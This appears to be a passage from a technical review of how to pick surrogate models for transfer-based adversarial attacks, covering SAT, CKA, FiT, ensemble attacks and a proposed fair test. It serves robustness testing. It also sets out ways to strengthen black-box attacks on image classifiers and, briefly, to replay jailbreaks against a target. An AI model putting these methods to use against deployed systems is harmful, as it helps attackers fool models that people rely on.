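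Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, treat transfer itself as a measure of similarity. They make adversarial examples on network $A$ and test them on network $B$, then do the same in the other direction. Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT) is the logarithm of the average success rate in percent:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb 1[A(x_B)\neq y] + \mathbb 1[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

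Here $X_{AB}$ is the set of pictures that both networks label correctly, $y$ is the correct label, and $x_A$ is the adversarial version of $x$ made on $A$. $\mathbb 1$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every attack succeeds, SAT is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using a 50-step attack with a budget of 8/255. They also compared networks that shared an architecture, either ResNet-50 or the small vision transformer ViT-S. The table converts each average SAT back into a success rate.

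| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as data augmentation | 26% | 31% |

For the 69 different architectures, the figure is 15%. To find out which design choices mattered, the researchers described each network by 13 features and trained a model to predict SAT from the differences between networks in these features. The base architecture, such as convolutional or transformer, had the largest effect. The design of the input layer also mattered considerably, while finer details such as the type of convolution had little influence.

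Computing SAT requires running the attacks, so it can't predict transfer with little compute. It also averages attack success rates in both directions, while a tester needs only the rate from surrogate to target. If attacks from surrogate to target succeed 60% of the time and attacks in the reverse direction succeed 10% of the time, the average is 35%.

On eight of the networks, SAT scores from the basic attack had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks. A tester may therefore be able to rank candidates with a simple attack before running ones that need more compute. The eight networks had no special defences, so this may not hold for defended models.

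### What a short trial attack costs

The case for CKA depends partly on how little computation it needs, but a small trial attack also needs little. In the next table, computing one gradient is assumed to take as long as three forward passes, each of which runs one picture through a network. The table leaves out work on the target that the tester does only once.

| Method | Forward passes per candidate |
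|---|---|
| CKA on 1,000 photographs | 1,000 |
| CKA on 10,000 photographs | 10,000 |
| Gradient alignment on 1,000 photographs | 3,000 |
| Trial attack on 100 photographs, 10 steps | 3,100 |
| SAT on 5,000 photographs, 50 steps | 760,000 |

The trial takes about three times as much work as the smaller CKA comparison and a third as much as the larger one. It measures the quantity the tester wants, with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is accurate enough to discard weak candidates and keep the best ones for a full test. A larger trial is more precise. When Hwang and colleagues repeated their measurement for one pair of networks on ten samples of 500 pictures, the success rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

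CKA could save more work when each attack takes a long search to find, as some jailbreaks do. Even then, a tester can replay known jailbreaks on the target, which requires only its answers.

### Choosing for an unfamiliar target

An outsider has neither the target's activations nor its gradients. Maho and colleagues designed a score called FiT for this situation. For a candidate $s$, a target $t$ and a picture $x$,

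$$\mathrm{FiT}(s,t,x) = \mathrm{ModSim}(s,t)\times\mathrm{TransQ}(s,x)$$

ModSim measures how similar the candidate's outputs are to the target's on 200 ordinary photographs, so it takes 200 queries. TransQ requires none. The attacker makes an adversarial example on the candidate and tries it on the other available models, increasing the perturbation until each one makes a mistake. If $d_{s,\sigma}$ is the distortion at which model $\sigma$ fails, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of available models, then

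$$\mathrm{TransQ}(s,x) = \left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{\sigma\in\mathcal F} d_{s,\sigma}\right)^{-1}$$

A candidate scores well if small perturbations made with it fool many other models. The next table gives one attack's results on the researchers' scale, where 0 matches a query attack and 1 matches a white-box attack.

| How the attacker chooses | Queries used for choosing | Score | Shortfall from the best choice |
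|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| ModSim | 200 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| TransQ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| FiT | 200 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Best surrogate for each picture | – | 0.52 | 0 |

A random choice of surrogate can be very poor. For one photograph of a tram, the best surrogate fooled the target with a distortion of 6.9 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, while FiT's choice needed 7.5, a random one 33.3 and the worst 128.7. With another attack method, random choice scored −0.72 on average. The scores apply to an attacker who can find the smallest distortion that works, which takes a few more queries to the target.

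Similarity to the target added only 0.02 to what TransQ achieved alone. The comparison somewhat favours TransQ, which can choose a different surrogate for each picture, while ModSim chooses one per target. The researchers also excluded candidates with the target's own architecture, which probably made similarity less useful. Still, some candidates were good or bad surrogates for every target. For example, a small model called PiT always transferred well, and one called DPN68b always transferred badly.

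A tester can measure this general strength once and reuse it for every new target, so CKA would be worth computing only if it led to better choices of surrogate.

### Architecture and patterns of perturbation

The simplest rule is to choose a surrogate from the target's own family. *BlackboxBench* tests this rule on all 144 surrogate-target combinations of 12 networks from four families, two convolutional (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer (ViT and Swin). Attacks transferred well within every family but unevenly between families. For example, they transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, despite the two families' different mechanisms. *BlackboxBench* therefore concludes that architectural similarity is "neither a reliable nor measurable predictor of transferability".

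This seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that architecture matters most, but their results suggest an explanation. When they grouped their 69 networks by SAT, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T and the transformer Swin-T fell into the same group. Both start by dividing the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The labels "convolutional" and "transformer" may therefore be too coarse, and a tester could also match the input layer.

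The best choice of surrogate also depends on whether the networks have defences. *BlackboxBench* compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures. Under one attack, the best surrogate for the defended ResNet-50 was a defended ConvNeXt rather than the ordinary ResNet-50. A sensible rule for choosing from model descriptions alone would be to match the defence first and the architecture second.

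The benchmark proposes comparing networks by a measure called Adversarial Divergence instead of by architecture. Many different perturbations of a picture can fool a network, and some are more typical of that network than others. Adversarial Divergence compares the distributions of these perturbations for two networks, given the same clean pictures. Pairs with low divergence had high transfer success, although the evidence is mainly that two heatmaps look alike.

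Adversarial Divergence requires information about which perturbations fool the target. The target's owner can get this through white-box attacks, but an outsider would have to query the target. The tester must also model the distributions, so a short trial attack is a more direct way to rank candidates. Adversarial Divergence could be more useful for removing near-duplicates from a pool of surrogates, which doesn't require the target.

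### Predicting transfer from shared features

In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict transfer without running attacks, as the CKA proposal does. They recorded the surrogate's activations on a set of pictures and compressed them into a few dimensions with the UMAP algorithm. They then compressed the target's activations the same way and measured the distance between the two sets of points. This distance is the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other, so a single outlier can determine it.

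The researchers tested five networks on three datasets with the single-step attack from the panda example. The distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the target's accuracy under attack, and a straight-line fit explained 32% of the variation in that accuracy. They conclude that shared features help attacks transfer.

The direction of this result is unclear. The paper first defines a more successful attack as one that leaves accuracy lower. By that definition, the negative correlation means attacks did worse between networks with similar features. The results section then treats high accuracy as success, which gives the opposite conclusion.

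Unlike CKA, the distance also depends on the arbitrary order of the units, because it matches them by position, for example the target's third unit with the surrogate's third unit. If one network has fewer units, the researchers fill the gap with zeros, which does not fix the mismatch. Computing the distance takes about as much work as computing CKA, but this evidence gives a tester no reason to prefer it.

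### Attacking with several surrogates at once

An attacker can use several surrogates at once. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports results for the same basic attack with one surrogate and with four. Examples made on ResNet-50 alone fooled four transformer-based networks 22.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.4% for examples made on ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks together. A tester who tries surrogates only one at a time can therefore greatly underestimate the worst-case risk.

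Using more surrogates takes more computation, but the attacker can avoid most of the increase by changing the set of surrogates during the attack. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* calls this a Selective Ensemble Attack. The next table shows its average success against eight targets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a pool of 20 surrogates.

| Surrogates used at each of ten steps | Average success | Relative cost |
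|---|---|---|
| The same four | 72.6% | 1 |
| A different random four | 88.4% | 1 |
| All 20 | 93.2% | 5 |

Across eight versions of the attack, changing the set raised the success rate by an average of 8.5 percentage points using the same resources. The gain was smaller for versions that already transferred well.

Careful selection within the pool did not help. With two surrogates per step, random selection without repeats reached 85.5%, compared with 83.0% for a method that adjusts each model's chance of selection during the attack. The random method ensured that the attack used all 20 models.

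Variety in the pool did help. In a test with fixed sets of four surrogates, attacks using one surrogate from each of four families succeeded 78.5% of the time, while those using a single family succeeded between 65.6% and 76.5% of the time. A tester who has the resources for this kind of attack may gain more from assembling a varied pool than from ranking its members by CKA.

### Scoring a choice by the transfer it misses

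To compare these methods, a tester needs a score that reflects the purpose of the choice. For worst-case risk, a suitable score is the selection loss, the transfer success that the tester misses by not choosing the best available surrogate. If $P$ is the whole pool of candidates and $G$ is the group the tester selects,

$$\mathrm{loss}(G,t) = \max_{s\in P}\mathrm{ASR}(s,t) - \max_{s\in G}\mathrm{ASR}(s,t)$$

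Suppose a pool contains three surrogates with these invented values:

| Surrogate | CKA with the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 40% |
| B | 0.45 | 62% |
| C | 0.35 | 35% |

A tester who chooses the surrogate with the highest CKA score tests only surrogate A and reports a worst case of 40%. The true worst case in this pool is 62%, so the tester underestimates it by 22 points. Choosing one surrogate at random would underestimate it by 16 points on average.

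Cox and Bunzel's thresholds for similar and dissimilar surrogates would select A and C, which also loses 22 points. A random pair would lose only seven on average, because two of the three possible pairs include B.

In this example, CKA and success have a positive correlation of 0.17. Studies of CKA and transfer should report the selection loss alongside any correlation, because a correlation describes the whole pool, while estimating the worst case depends only on finding the strongest surrogate. For average risk, the relevant error is the difference between the tester's estimate and the true average, and the natural baseline is a random sample of surrogates.

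### Measuring attack success reliably

The selection loss is unreliable if the success rates used to compute it count ordinary mistakes as transfer, as the benchmark's results show. Four attacks from ResNet-50 had success rates of 36.5% to 66.5% against VGG-16, but only 39.7% to 40.8% against an adversarially trained model. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong answer to an attacked picture, so the adversarially trained model would probably have made most of these mistakes without the attack. The usual way to avoid this is to count only pictures that the target labels correctly before the attack.

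*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also recommends saving the attacked pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving rounds the colour values to whole numbers, which can remove part of a perturbation, and a real attacker usually has to send a file. The exact version of each model's weights also matters, because newer training methods have changed the robustness of some standard downloadable models.

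The type of attack can also make transfer look easier than it is. The common test is an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore adds targeted attacks at the same budget and at 4/255. A tester comparing selection methods could do the same, since a method that works only when almost every surrogate succeeds is of little use.

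Random error can inflate the selection loss, because the loss is calculated from the highest measured rate. Suppose 20 surrogates all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on 100 pictures. If their errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 59% on average. Any selection method would then appear to lose about nine points on average, even though the surrogates are equally good. The tester can reduce this error by identifying the best surrogate on one set of pictures and measuring its success rate on another.

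The pool should resemble what an attacker could use. It should include undertrained surrogates, which can work better than fully trained ones. It should also include groups of surrogates attacked together and fine-tuned surrogates. In the benchmark, one fine-tuning method raised the average success rate of attacks made with ResNet-50 from 38.3% to 86.4%.

### A fair test of CKA

A fair test would hold out one network at a time as the target. CKA needs no training, but the tester still has to choose a layer, a kernel and a way to combine layer scores, and should do so using only the other networks. The tester would then select surrogates for the target and record the loss. Holding out the target's whole family gives a stricter test, because results for a closely related network can reveal most of the answer.

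CKA should then compete with simple rules given the same number of surrogates to test:

- a random choice
- the same family as the target, with the same kind of defence
- the closest size, or the closest accuracy on ordinary pictures
- the candidate with the highest average success against other known targets
- gradient alignment
- a short trial attack

The average-success rule could be hard to improve on. In Klause and Bunzel's study, AlexNet was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks, so always choosing it would often have worked without any similarity score. Choosing a surrogate by its robustness is a weaker rule, since Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent relation between robustness and transfer among defended models.

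To check whether CKA's results could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the names of the networks in the CKA table. Each shuffle must leave the table of attack results unchanged and move a network's row and column together, which keeps the links between pairs that share a network. The tester then uses the shuffled table to select surrogates and computes the average loss. If few shuffles give a loss as low as the real table's, CKA probably contains useful information.

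That information might just be which family each model belongs to. Shuffling names only within families tests whether CKA adds anything beyond that. With 12 networks in four families of three, there are $6^4 = 1{,}296$ such arrangements, enough for a meaningful test.

The tester should repeat the comparison with other probe inputs and with both the usual and the debiased estimator, and report how often the selected surrogate changes. The tester should also name one version in advance as the main test. For example, two estimators, three sets of probe inputs and four layers make 24 versions. If CKA were useless and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold would be 71%. The real versions overlap, so the chance is lower, but reporting only the best one would still be misleading.

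Part of this test can be done with existing data. Wertheizer and colleagues released the CKA scores for every pair of their 20 language models and published the success rates of attacks between them. Anyone can use these to compute the selection loss for each target and compare CKA with model family or average success. Changing the probe inputs or the estimator would require recording the activations again.
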